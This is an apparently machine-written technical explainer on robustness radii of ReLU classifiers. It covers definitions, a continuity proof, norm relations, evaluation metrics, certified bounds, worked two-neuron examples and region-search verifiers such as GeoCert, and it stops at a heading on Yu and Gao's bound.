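# Robust spheres and the robustness radius of a deep network classifier

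## What a robust sphere is and why continuity guarantees one

A robust sphere is a ball around an input to a neural network classifier inside which the classifier gives every point the correct label. The robustness radius of that input is the radius of the largest such ball. Researchers use these notions to measure how vulnerable deep networks are to adversarial examples, which are points that lie close to a correctly classified input but get a different label. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) show a traffic sign that a network correctly classifies as "go right or straight", but classifies as "go left or straight" after a change of Euclidean length 0.88. The image's robustness radius in Euclidean distance is therefore at most 0.88. It may be much smaller, because there could be a closer point that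 the network misclassifies.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with provable robustness, traces the subject to two groups that worked independently. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that small malicious changes to an input can defeat support vector machines and neural networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". The tutorial also notes that adversarial examples take little computation to find but rarely turn up by chance. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor guide to the radius, which depends on the worst point in the ball rather than a typical one.

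### Scores, margin and distance

A ReLU network takes a list x of n numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1) and passes it through L hidden layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0) to every coordinate. The last layer does the same without the ReLU. In symbols, starting from h₀ = x,

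h_l = ReLU(W_l h_{l−1} + b_l) for l = 1, …, L, and F(x) = W_{L+1} h_L + b_{L+1}.

The output F(x) is a list of m scores, one for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Let y be the correct class of x. The margin is the score of y minus the highest score of any other class:

M(x) = F_y(x) − max_{j≠y} F_j(x).

It is positive when the network classifies x correctly without a tie and negative when another class has the highest score. The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which the two highest scores are equal.

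A robustness radius must be stated with a norm, which measures the size of a change to the input. Three norms are common. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes of all pixels, the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change of any single pixel. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 coordinates, brightening every pixel by 0.1 has L∞ size 0.1, L2 size 2.8 and L1 size 78.4. Turning one pixel from black (0) to white (1) has size 1 in all three norms, so it is the larger change in L∞ but the smaller one in L2 and L1.

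### The definition and its other names

The definition used here comes from *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Wang and Gao, 2022), a version of which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. The paper studies attacks in which someone slightly alters a network's weights so that its accuracy hardly changes but its resistance to adversarial examples collapses. Accuracy does not reveal this damage, so studying it requires a separate measure of robustness.

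For a given norm, a robust sphere of a sample x₀ with correct label y is a set {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r} in which the network gives every x the label y. (Strictly, this set is a ball, and a sphere is only its surface.) The robustness radius of x₀ is the supremum of all such r, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds. If the network misclassifies x₀ itself, the robustness radius is zero.

Other papers use different names for nearly the same number. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, call it pointwise robustness and measure it in the L∞ norm. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call it the minimum adversarial distortion, the size of the smallest change that alters the label. Wu and colleagues call it the maximum safe radius and define it for one wrong target class at a time.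 The smallest of these values over all wrong classes is the radius for any change of label.

The two conventions for the radius differ only for inputs that the network misclassifies. One sets the radius of these inputs to zero, so the radius reflects correctness as well as stability. Bastani's and Weng's groups instead compare the label of each nearby point with the label that the network gives the sample, even if that label is wrong. Under their definitions, a misclassified image can have a large radius if the network makes the same mistake throughout a wide neighbourhood. Brau and colleagues note that robustness certificates in general show that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

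### Why every correctly classified sample has a robust sphere

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, write out the proof as a short lemma. It runs as follows.

1. The scores are continuous functions of the input. A matrix multiplication followed by an addition is continuous, ReLU is continuous (its graph has a corner but no jump), and a chain of continuous functions is continuous.
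2. For each wrong class j, the gap g_j(x) = F_y(x) − F_j(x) is a difference of two continuous functions and so is continuous too.
3. At the sample x₀ the correct class has the strictly highest score. Every gap g_j(x₀) is therefore a positive number; call it ξ_j.
4. By the definition of continuity there is a distance η_j > 0 such that g_j changes by less than ξ_j as long as x stays within η_j of x₀. A gap that starts at ξ_j and changes by less than ξ_j is still positive.
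5. Let η be the smallest of the η_j. There are only finitely many classes, so η is positive. Within distance η of x₀ all gaps are positive at once, and the network gives the correct label.

Any ball around x₀ of radius less than η is a robust sphere. The margin, which is the smallest of the gaps, gives a shorter argument. It is continuous and positive at x₀, so it is positive throughout some ball around x₀.

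The third step uses the strict maximum. If two classes tie at the sample, a software rule may still pick the right one, but an arbitrarily small change to the input can then change the label. The first step uses the continuity of the scores. Suppose a network contained a step function and its margin were 1 for x ≥ 0 and −1 for x < 0. The sample x = 0 would then have a margin of 1 but a robustness radius of zero. Huang and colleagues note that almost all networks on real-valued inputs are continuous, except those with step functions. Rounding on a real computer also breaks the assumption, though more subtly. Only the scores have to be continuous. The label jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary, which is unavoidable for any classifier with two labels on a connected space.

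The lemma also applies to adversarial examples. If a wrong class has strictly the highest score at some point near x₀, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that point, so adversarial examples of this kind are never isolated.

Nothing in the proof depends on which of the three norms measures the distance. For any change v of n coordinates,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁ ≤ n‖v‖∞,

so a ball in one norm always has a smaller ball of each other norm inside it. If the radius is positive in one norm, it is positive in all. The values can still lie far apart. The inequalities put the L∞ radius below the L2 radius and the L2 radius below the L1 radius, and they allow the L1 radius to be up to n times the L∞ radius, a factor of 784 for the small image above.

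Some work on adversarial examples measures distance by the number of changed pixels, called L0. This distance is not a norm, and the continuity argument gives no useful guarantee for it. The count takes only whole values, so a ball of radius 0.5 contains only the sample and is trivially a robust sphere. A ball of radius 1 contains every image in which one pixel has gone from black to white, which is not a small change in the sense that continuity requires. Wu and colleagues, whose guarantees rest on a continuity assumption, say that their results do not extend to this distance.

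### Why the proof gives no size

Suppose a network takes a single number x between 0 and 1 and computes two scores, a constant 1 for the correct class and kx for the wrong one, where k ≥ 1 is a weight. The margin is 1 − kx, which equals 1 at the sample x = 0 for every k. The scores tie at x = 1/k, and beyond that point the network gives the wrong label, so the sample's robustness radius is 1/k. The radius is 0.1 for k = 10 and 0.001 for k = 1000, although all these networks are continuous and have the same margin at the sample.

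A large margin therefore does not imply a large radius. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the margin by 100 but changes no labels, so the radius stays the same. Converting a margin into a distance also requires a bound on how fast the margin can fall. A Lipschitz constant provides one, because it bounds how much a function can change per unit of change in its input. For 1 − kx, the constant is k.

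The freedom illustrated by the network 1 − kx extends beyond toy examples. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, small changes to the weights of a sufficiently deep trained network can push its robustness measure below any chosen bound without changing its accuracy. For trained networks in use, Huang and colleagues cite a finding on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A well-trained network had adversarial examples within radius 2/255, or two brightness levels out of 255, for more than 90% of the images. On images stored with 256 levels per pixel, an L∞ radius below 1/255 offers no protection, since the smallest possible change to a pixel is larger than that.

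Continuity gives each correctly classified sample a positive radius, and the smallest of finitely many positive numbers is positive. So for any finite test set, a single ε > 0 works for all the correctly classified images in it. The radius also cannot drop suddenly between nearby points. If a sample has radius r, any point at distance d < r with the same correct label has radius at least r − d, because the ball of that size around the point lies inside the original ball.

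No single ε works for the whole input space, however, unless the network gives only one label. If every input had the same label as all points within some fixed distance r, we could walk in a straight line from an input a with label 1 to an input b with label 2 in steps shorter than r. No step would change the label, so b would also have label 1, a contradiction. The infimum of the radius over the whole space is therefore zero. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) likewise remark in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that only a constant classifier has a positive lower bound on the radius everywhere. Their remark requires the space to be connected, as the cube of all possible images is. If the inputs formed only two well-separated clusters, a classifier could label each cluster correctly and have a large radius at every point.

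### Supremum, ties and the pixel range

Yu and colleagues define the robustness radius as a maximum, the largest ζ such that every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ζ gets the correct label, but a largest ζ may not exist. In the example with margin 1 − kx, every ζ below 1/k meets this condition, and at ζ = 1/k the ball contains the point where the scores tie. If a tie counts as a failure, 1/k doesn't qualify, and there is no largest number below it. If the software resolves ties in favour of the class with the lower index and the correct class comes first, 1/k also qualifies and the maximum exists. Renumbering the classes so that the correct class loses the tie would remove the maximum. The supremum is 1/k in both cases.

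Ties can also fill whole regions, because a ReLU network may be constant where its units are switched off. In that case, the rule for ties can change even the supremum. Counting every tie as a failure removes the ambiguity. The failures are then the points with M(x) ≤ 0. If there are any, one of them is nearest to x₀, because the margin is continuous and the cube of images is closed and bounded. Its distance from x₀ is the robustness radius. The margin at this point is zero, because it is continuous and positive at every closer point. The closed ball of that radius therefore contains a tie, so the supremum is not attained.

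If the network makes no errors in the cube [0,1]^n, every radius passes and the supremum is infinite, because the definition only covers inputs in that cube. For example, suppose the sample is a single black pixel, x = 0, and the network's margin is 0.2 + x. On the whole number line, the margin reaches zero at x = −0.2, at distance 0.2 from the sample. But the margin is positive for every pixel value from 0 to 1, so the radius is infinite. Restricting the ball to the pixel range can enlarge the radius but not shrink it, so a lower bound proved without the restriction still holds with it. An adversarial example outside the range is not evidence about the restricted radius.

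### From one sample to a data set

Each input has its own robustness radius, so comparing two classifiers requires summarising the radii of many inputs. The obvious summary is the average.

The average radius is a seriously flawed measure because a classifier that has learned nothing can score well on it. A network that labels every image "cat" has an infinite radius at every picture of a cat and radius zero at every other picture, so its average radius is infinite. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove a version of this for randomized smoothing, a method that replaces a network with a majority vote of its predictions on many noisy copies of the input. The vote yields a proven radius that grows with the winning class's share of the votes and with the number of copies. On a balanced two-class data set with 50 copies,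 a constant classifier has an average radius of 0.565, while a classifier whose base network is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input averages 0.544. With 100 copies the second classifier leads, 0.756 to 0.750, and with 200 the constant classifier leads again.

Sun's group also found that progress on easy inputs raises the average radius far more than progress on hard ones. Raising the share of correct votes from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Of ten papers in their survey that adapted the model and claimed a new record, seven based the claim on the average alone. The constant classifier example also applies to ordinary networks, but the steep gain from near-perfect votes does not, because it comes from the smoothing formula.

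Adversarial accuracy avoids the problem by fixing a radius ε in advance. It is the share of samples that the network classifies correctly and that have a robustness radius of at least ε, or the corresponding probability under the data distribution. Brau and colleagues call this robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues call it astuteness and distinguish it from robustness with respect to a distribution, which requires a large radius but not a correct label. With two equally frequent classes, the constant classifier scores 100% on robustness and 50% on astuteness.

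At ε = 0 adversarial accuracy is ordinary accuracy. On a finite test set it stays at that value until ε passes the smallest radius of a correctly classified sample, and then it falls. Which of two classifiers scores higher can depend on ε. Suppose one classifier has radii 0, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.66 on four samples, and another has 0.12 on all of them. The first has the larger average radius, 0.20 against 0.12. At ε = 0.1 the second has the higher adversarial accuracy, 100% against 50%, but at ε = 0.3 the first does, 25% against 0%. A curve of adversarial accuracy over many values of ε gives more information than any one of these numbers.

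Bastani and colleagues define two measures of failure. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with a radius of at most ε, and adversarial severity is the average radius among those inputs, so a small severity means that the failures lie very close to the inputs. In their experiments, ε was 20 brightness levels out of 255. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) instead uses "severity" for the plain average distance over all inputs, without ε.

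### Lower bounds, upper bounds and estimates

All these measures depend on the radius, which is usually unknown for a network of realistic size. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) gives a hardness result even for approximating it. Papers therefore usually report some other number as robustness, and it matters which number they use.

A lower bound, also called a certified radius, is a distance β from the sample within which provably no point gets a wrong label. The robustness radius is the largest possible certified radius. An upper bound is the distance to a known adversarial example, such as the traffic sign at 0.88. An estimate should be close to the robustness radius but is not proven to be a lower or upper bound. The most common estimate extrapolates the margin from its slope at the sample.

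A network with two hidden units shows how far bounds and estimates can be from the true robustness radius. Let the input x run from 0 to 1, with the sample at x = 0. The correct class has the constant score 2 and the wrong class has the score ReLU(x + 1) + 9·ReLU(x − 0.2), so the margin at the sample is 1. The margin falls at a rate of 1 up to x = 0.2 and at a rate of 10 after that, and reaches zero at the robustness radius, 0.28. Someone who knows only that the rate never exceeds 10 can prove a lower bound of 0.1. An attack that tries x = 0.5 finds a wrong label and gives an upper bound of 0.5. Extrapolating the slope at the sample gives an estimate of 1, more than three times the true value. If the steep piece came before the shallow one, the estimate would be too small.

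A failed attack gives no bound on the radius, because the search may have missed a nearby adversarial example, as Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Even a successful attack can be a misleading measure of progress. Bastani's group retrained a network on adversarial examples from an older search algorithm. The new network looked more robust than the old one when measured with that same algorithm, but not when measured with the group's own, more accurate search. The upper bound had risen because the older algorithm had become worse at finding nearby adversarial examples, and there was no good evidence that the radius had grown.

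Lower bounds underestimate the radius. Yu and colleagues observe that general-purpose lower bounds usually shrink exponentially with network depth, so they are very small for the deep networks used in practice. Methods that analyze one network around one sample give tighter bounds, though a gap remains. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares certified lower bounds with the upper bounds from a standard attack on ten images of handwritten digits. The lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller for networks trained in the ordinary way or on adversarial examples. The factor fell below 1.5 only for networks trained to be provably robust. The sample is small, and the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to weak proofs and how much to weak attacks.

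The same limits apply to adversarial accuracy. Counting the correctly classified samples with a certified radius of at least ε gives a lower bound, and counting the samples on which an attack within ε fails gives an upper bound. Wang and colleagues say that astuteness cannot be measured directly without certified lower bounds. In their experiments they use resistance to standard attacks as a substitute, so the values they obtain that way are upper bounds on their classifiers' astuteness on the test samples.

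## A two-neuron network whose radius can be worked out exactly

The margin of a ReLU network falls at different rates in different places, which is why bounds and estimates of its radius disagree. In a linear classifier, the rate is the same everywhere, so the radius is the margin divided by that rate. A small ReLU network has only a few linear pieces, so we can find its radius by hand by treating each piece as a linear classifier.

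### Linear classifiers and dual norms

Suppose a two-class classifier has the margin M(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and w·x stands for w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n. Adding a change δ to the input adds w·δ to the margin. The change of size t that lowers the margin most depends on the norm used to measure size.

- Under L1, the whole change goes into the coordinate whose weight has the largest absolute value. The margin falls by t times that value, which is the L∞ norm of w.
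- Under L2, the change points in the direction opposite to w. The margin falls by t times the L2 norm of w.
- Under L∞, every coordinate changes by t, against the sign of its weight. The margin falls by t times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm of w.

The norm that measures w is the dual of the norm that measures δ. L1 and L∞ are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual. Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖*‖δ‖, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm, confirms that no other change of the same size lowers the margin further. The margin of a correctly classified sample x₀ therefore first reaches zero at distance

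r(x₀) = M(x₀) / ‖w‖*.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this argument for the distance from a point to any hyperplane. Zhao calls the result a normalized margin, since the division cancels any rescaling of the scores.

Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and a sample has margin 10. The dual norms of the weights are 4 for L1, 5 for L2 and 7 for L∞, and dividing the margin by these gives radii of 2.5, 2 and 10/7 ≈ 1.43. The smallest changes that reach the boundary are (0, −2.5), (−1.2, −1.6) and (−10/7, −10/7), respectively, and each lowers the margin by exactly 10.

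With more than two classes, the formula applies to each wrong class separately, with w as the difference between the weights of the correct class and those of the wrong one. The radius is the smallest of the resulting distances, which is not always the distance to the runner-up's boundary. For example, if the runner-up trails the correct class by 1 and its w has dual norm 1, its boundary is at distance 1. A  class that trails by 2 is closer if its w has dual norm 4, because its boundary is then at distance 0.5.

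A linear classifier can make no errors and still have tiny radii. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2017), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, consider square images of n pixels that show either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical-line images and darker by a in the horizontal-line images. A classifier that just adds up the pixels separates the two classes perfectly, using only the difference in brightness, and no other error-free linear classifier has a larger average L2 radius. That radius is only √n·a. For images of 5 by 5 pixels and a = 0.01 it is 0.05, whereas turning a vertical line into a horizontal one takes a change of length about 2.8.

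Fawzi's group also proves that random noise is likely to change a linear classifier's label only if it is longer than the smallest adversarial change by a factor proportional to √n. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to w, so most of the noise's length has no effect on the margin.

### The network and its four linear regions

Now take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can be any real numbers, and two hidden units,

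P = ReLU(x₁ + 1) and Q = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1).

The network's two class scores are A = 4 − P and B = 2Q. At the sample (0, 0), P = 1 and Q = 0, so A = 3 and B = 0. The correct label is A, and the margin is 3.

P switches on at the line x₁ = −1 and Q at the line x₂ = x₁ + 1. These lines divide the plane into four linear regions. Within each region, every unit is either zero or a linear function of the inputs plus a constant, so the margin is also a linear function plus a constant. The table gives the margin in each region and the distance from the sample to the nearest point of the decision boundary inside that region.

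| Active units | Region | Margin | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P only (contains the sample) | x₁ ≥ −1, x₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 | 3 − x₁ | 3 at (3, 0) | 3 at (3, 0) | 3 at (3, 0) |
| P and Q | x₁ ≥ −1, x₂ ≥ x₁ + 1 | 5 + x₁ − 2x₂ | 2.5 at (0, 2.5) | √5 ≈ 2.24 at (−1, 2) | 2 at (−1, 2) |
| Q only | x₁ ≤ −1, x₂ ≥ x₁ + 1 | 6 + 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 3 at (−1.5, 1.5) | 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 at (−1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 at (−1.5, 1.5) |
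| Neither | x₁ ≤ −1, x₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 | 4 | no boundary | no boundary | no boundary |

All but one of these distances come directly from the linear formula. For example, in the region where only Q is active, the expression 6 + 2x₁ − 2x₂ equals 6 at the sample and has weights (2, −2). Dividing 6 by the dual norms of the weights, which are 2, 2√2 and 4, gives distances of 3, 2.12 and 1.5.

The exception is the L∞ distance in the region where both units are active. The formula gives 5/3, at the point (−5/3, 5/3), but this point has x₁ < −1 and so lies outside the region. The expression 5 + x₁ − 2x₂ does not describe the margin there, and the true margin at this point is −2/3, not 0. Inside the region, the decision boundary is only the segment from (−1, 2) to (3, 4), and its nearest point is the end (−1, 2), at distance 2. The formula measures the distance to the whole infinite line, so it always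 gives a lower bound on the distance to the part of the line inside the region.

The robustness radius is the smallest number in each column, which is 2.5 under L1, 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 under L2 and 1.5 under L∞. Under L2 and L∞, the nearest failure is (−1.5, 1.5), where only Q is active. That point is at distance 3 under L1, so the nearest failure is instead (0, 2.5), which lies in a different linear region and is reached by changing x₂ alone.

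None of these points lies in the sample's own region. The first-order estimate extends the formula 3 − x₁ beyond that region, so it gives a radius of 3 in every norm, twice the true L∞ value.

A network with a known radius can also be used to test software. For this one, a program that checks L∞ balls should accept every radius below 1.5 and reject every radius above it. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea on a larger scale. One of its methods computes the exact L∞ radius of a ReLU network and chooses a ball slightly smaller than that, so the test case is certain to be robust but hard to verify. The paper's collection of such cases revealed several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers.

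### How the radii in different norms constrain each other

Let r₁, r₂ and r∞ be the radii of one sample under L1, L2 and L∞. The inequalities between norms given earlier imply that r∞ ≤ r₂ ≤ r₁ ≤ n·r∞.

The L2 radius also has a tighter upper limit. None of the n coordinates of the nearest failure under L∞ differs from the sample by more than r∞, so the L2 distance of that failure is at most the square root of n·r∞². Therefore

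r₂ ≤ √n·r∞.

The two-neuron network has n = 2. Its L∞, L2 and L1 radii are in the expected order, 1.5 ≤ 2.12 ≤ 2.5. The upper limits are √2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.12 for L2 and 2 × 1.5 = 3 for L1. The L2 radius equals its limit because the nearest failure in L2 changes both coordinates by the same amount. The L1 radius is below its limit because the failure at (0, 2.5) is closer in L1.

The inequalities tie the two radii together closely in two dimensions but only loosely for images. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard data set, have n = 784 pixels, and √784 = 28. If a digit has an L∞ radius of 0.1, its L2 radius can be anything from 0.1 to 2.8. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has n = 3072, and √3072 ≈ 55.4. An L2 radius of 0.1 on such a photograph guarantees an L∞ radius of only 0.1/55.4 ≈ 0.0018. This is less than half of one brightness level out of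 255, so the L∞ guarantee does not cover even a one-level change.

The classifier that adds up the pixels of the line images is at one extreme. Its weights are all equal, so its radii are a under L∞, √n·a under L2 and n·a under L1. A linear classifier that depends on a single pixel is at the other extreme, with the same radius in all three norms.

Knowing two of the radii narrows down the remaining one. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, start from the fact that the correct side of a linear classifier's boundary is a half-space. If it contains an L1 ball of radius ρ₁ and an L∞ ball of radius ρ∞, it also contains every point on a line segment between the two balls. The largest L2 ball that fits into this combined shape has radius

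ρ₁ / √(ρ₁/ρ∞ − α + α²),

where α is the fractional part of ρ₁/ρ∞. (This holds when neither of the two balls contains the other.) For the classifier with weights (3, 4), ρ₁ = 2.5 and ρ∞ = 10/7, so the ratio is 1.75, α is 0.75, and the formula gives 2.5/1.25 = 2. That is the exact L2 radius, whereas the norm inequalities alone only prove 2.5/√2 ≈ 1.77. In higher dimensions there is more to gain. The L2 ball that fits into the combined shape can be about 3.8 times as large as the one that fits into the two original balls at n = 784, and about 5.3 times at n = 3072. For a ReLU network, however, the argument only works as long as both balls stay inside one linear region.

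### A certificate from the sample's own region

Going through all linear regions is easy when there are four of them. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein show how much a single region can reveal. They compute two distances from the sample, both with the linear formula:

- d_B, the distance to the nearest edge of the sample's region, where some hidden unit switches on or off;
- d_D, the distance to the decision hyperplane of that region, meaning the place where its margin formula reaches zero, even if this lies outside the region.

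If d_D ≤ d_B, the nearest point of the decision hyperplane is still inside the region where the formula holds. No failure can be closer, so d_D is the exact robustness radius. If d_B < d_D, the label cannot change before the edge of the region, so d_B is a certified radius, but the formula does not determine what happens beyond the edge.

In the two-neuron network, the edge x₁ = −1 is at distance 1 from the input in every norm. The edge x₂ = x₁ + 1 has weights (−1, 1), so its distance is 1 under L1, 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 under L2 and 0.5 under L∞. The decision hyperplane x₁ = 3 is at distance 3. The certified radii are therefore 1, 0.71 and 0.5, while the true radii are 2.5, 2.12 and 1.5. The certified radius is 40% of the true radius under L1 and a third of it under L2 and L∞.

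Computing the certificate takes little more computation than running the network once, but the certificate is weak in larger networks because every hidden unit can add an edge close to the sample. Croce and colleagues found that, for ordinarily trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, it gave the exact L2 radius for 0.02% of test images in MNIST, 0.37% in Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 1.12% in a set of German traffic signs.

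They then added a penalty to the training, the maximum margin regularizer, which applies whenever a region edge or a decision hyperplane comes closer to a training image than a chosen distance. With this penalty the share rose to 11% on Fashion-MNIST and above 99% on traffic signs, where the test error also fell slightly. On MNIST it reached only 0.2%, and for convolutional networks, the usual type for images, it stayed below 0.1% on all three data sets. So the method can make the radius easy to compute for some networks, but only by training them with this penalty, and it offers little for a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

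For the traffic-sign network, the group computed exact radii for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images and used them to evaluate a well-known attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The attack's adversarial examples were at least 10% farther away than the nearest adversarial example for 18.5% of the test images, and 235% farther in the worst case. Because this network was trained to have large linear regions, the attack's error could be quite different on other networks.

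### GeoCert: searching region by region

When the edge of the region is closer to the sample than the decision boundary, the natural next step is to check the region on the other side. Croce and colleagues do this for up to five neighbouring regions. In *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) continue until the radius is exact. Their algorithm, GeoCert, keeps a list of walls between regions and pieces of decision boundary, sorted by distance from the sample, and always takes the nearest one next. It runs as follows on the two-neuron network under L∞.

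1. The search starts in the sample's region, where only P is active. The walls of this region are at distances 0.5 and 1, and its piece of decision boundary is at 3.
2. The nearest item is the wall at 0.5. Behind it lies the region where both units are active, which adds a wall at distance 1 and a piece of decision boundary at 2.
3. The nearest items are now walls at distance 1, all on the line x₁ = −1. Behind them lie the region where neither unit is active, which has no decision boundary, and the region where only Q is active, which has a piece at 1.5. The wall between these two regions is also at distance 1 and leads nowhere new.
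4. The nearest remaining item is the piece of decision boundary at 1.5. The search has covered everything closer, so the radius is 1.5.

The distance to the nearest item on the list is a certified radius at every stage. Here it rises from 0.5 to 1 and then to 1.5, and a user who runs out of time can stop and keep the last value. The method relies on a proof by Jordan's group that the regions of a ReLU network always meet along complete shared faces, as the cells of a honeycomb do, so each wall has at most one new region behind it.

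Each step takes a lot of computation because the method is exact. The linear formula gives the distance to the infinite extension of a wall, but GeoCert needs the distance to the wall itself, which requires solving a linear program under L1 and L∞ and a quadratic program under L2. The number of regions is a bigger obstacle. Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020) note in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units.

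Jordan and colleagues ran GeoCert on 128 MNIST images with two networks that only distinguish ones from sevens. For the network with 40 hidden units, the average exact radius was 0.187 under L∞ and 1.607 under L2, and the computation took 4 and 22 seconds per image, respectively. For the network with 70 units, the averages were 0.191 and 1.555, and the computation took 1.3 and 4.8 seconds. The larger network took less time, so the number of units alone does not determine the running time. In both networks, the average L2 radius is eight to nine times the average L∞ radius, well within the range of 1 to 28 that the norm inequalities allow.

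Another method, which gives the whole problem to a solver that branches over the states of the units, found the same radii faster. GeoCert did better on a network with three layers of 20 units, where neither method finished within five minutes. On one image, for example, GeoCert had certified a radius of 2.25 by then, compared with 2.0 for the other method. Part of this advantage is an artefact, because the other method tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

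In an independent test of L2 robustness, GeoCert ran out of time more often on deeper networks. Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, gave it two minutes per image to decide whether the radius was at least 0.25, which is easier than computing the radius. They used 100 MNIST images and networks with layers of 20 units. GeoCert failed to finish on 9 images for the three-layer network, 42 for the six-layer network and 80 for the nine-layer network. Under L∞, with a radius of 0.01, it failed on at most 3 images.

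Two later algorithms reduce the computation. LayerCert, by Lim and colleagues, searches the regions one network layer at a time, which provably requires fewer and smaller optimization problems. Fromherz and colleagues avoid these problems by using the linear formula to measure distances to the infinite extensions. This cut the median time on the three-layer network from 11 seconds to 0.012 seconds. But their algorithm sometimes returns "unknown", because the nearest point on an extended boundary can lie outside its region, as (−5/3, 5/3) does above. On a network with nine layers and a total of 180 hidden units, it still ran out of time on 37 of the 100 images.

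## Handwritten zeros and ones: bounding the radius by the size of the weights

Searching the linear regions one by one is practical only for small networks. Another method needs far less computation because it uses only the size of the weights, which limits how fast the margin can fall anywhere. The resulting certified radius is often much smaller than the true one. In a published example with handwritten digits, the certified radius was much too large because the proof contained an error.

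### The margin divided by its Lipschitz constant

Let K be a Lipschitz constant of the margin, so that the margin changes by at most K for every unit of change to the input. Within distance r of a sample x₀ the margin can then fall by at most Kr, and it stays positive as long as Kr is less than M(x₀). Therefore

r(x₀) ≥ M(x₀) / K.

For a linear classifier, K is the dual norm of the weights and the bound is exact. For a ReLU network, the bound usually underestimates the radius, because the slope may be steepest far from the sample or in a direction that doesn't lead to a misclassification.

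Many papers state a constant L for the whole list of scores instead of for the margin. Brau and colleagues then divide the margin by √2·L under L2. The factor √2 is needed because a change can raise a wrong score while lowering the correct one, so if the list of scores moves by a Euclidean length s, the gap between two of them can shrink by up to √2·s. Under L∞, both scores can move by the full amount, so the divisor is 2L. Under L1, the sizes of the two movements add up to at most the total, so the divisor is L.

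The simplest way to find a Lipschitz constant of the network is to multiply the norms of its weight matrices. The norm of a matrix W is the largest factor, ‖Wv‖/‖v‖, by which it can stretch a change v. Under L1 this is the largest sum of absolute values in a column, under L∞ it is the largest such sum in a row, and under L2 it is the largest singular value of W, also called the spectral norm. The product is a valid constant because adding biases does not affect a change and ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives this product for a general norm.

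*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", also computed a bound of this kind for each layer of an ImageNet classifier. The paper points out that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not prove that any exist.

In the two-neuron network above, the hidden layer's weight matrix has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The margin, 4 − P − 2Q, gives the hidden units weights (−1, −2) and equals 3 at the sample. The table compares the product of norms with the largest slope in any of the four linear regions.

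| Norm | Product of norms | Radius from product | Largest slope | Radius from slope | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| L2 | 1.62 × 2.24 ≈ 3.62 | 0.83 | 2.83 | 1.06 | 2.12 |
| L∞ | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

In the L∞ row, the product overestimates the steepest slope for two reasons. First, a change of size 1 can move Q by 2 but P by only 1. The product uses 2 for both units, which gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 instead of 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Second, even 5 is too high, because raising P requires a larger x₁ and raising Q by the full 2 requires a smaller one. The steepest slope that occurs is 4, in the region where only Q is active.

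That slope of 4 still gives only half of the true radius. On the straight path from the sample to the nearest failure at (−1.5, 1.5), the margin first rises from 3 to 3.5. It then falls at a rate of 3, and falls at a rate of 4 only over the last third of the path.

### Yu and Gao's bound for zeros and ones

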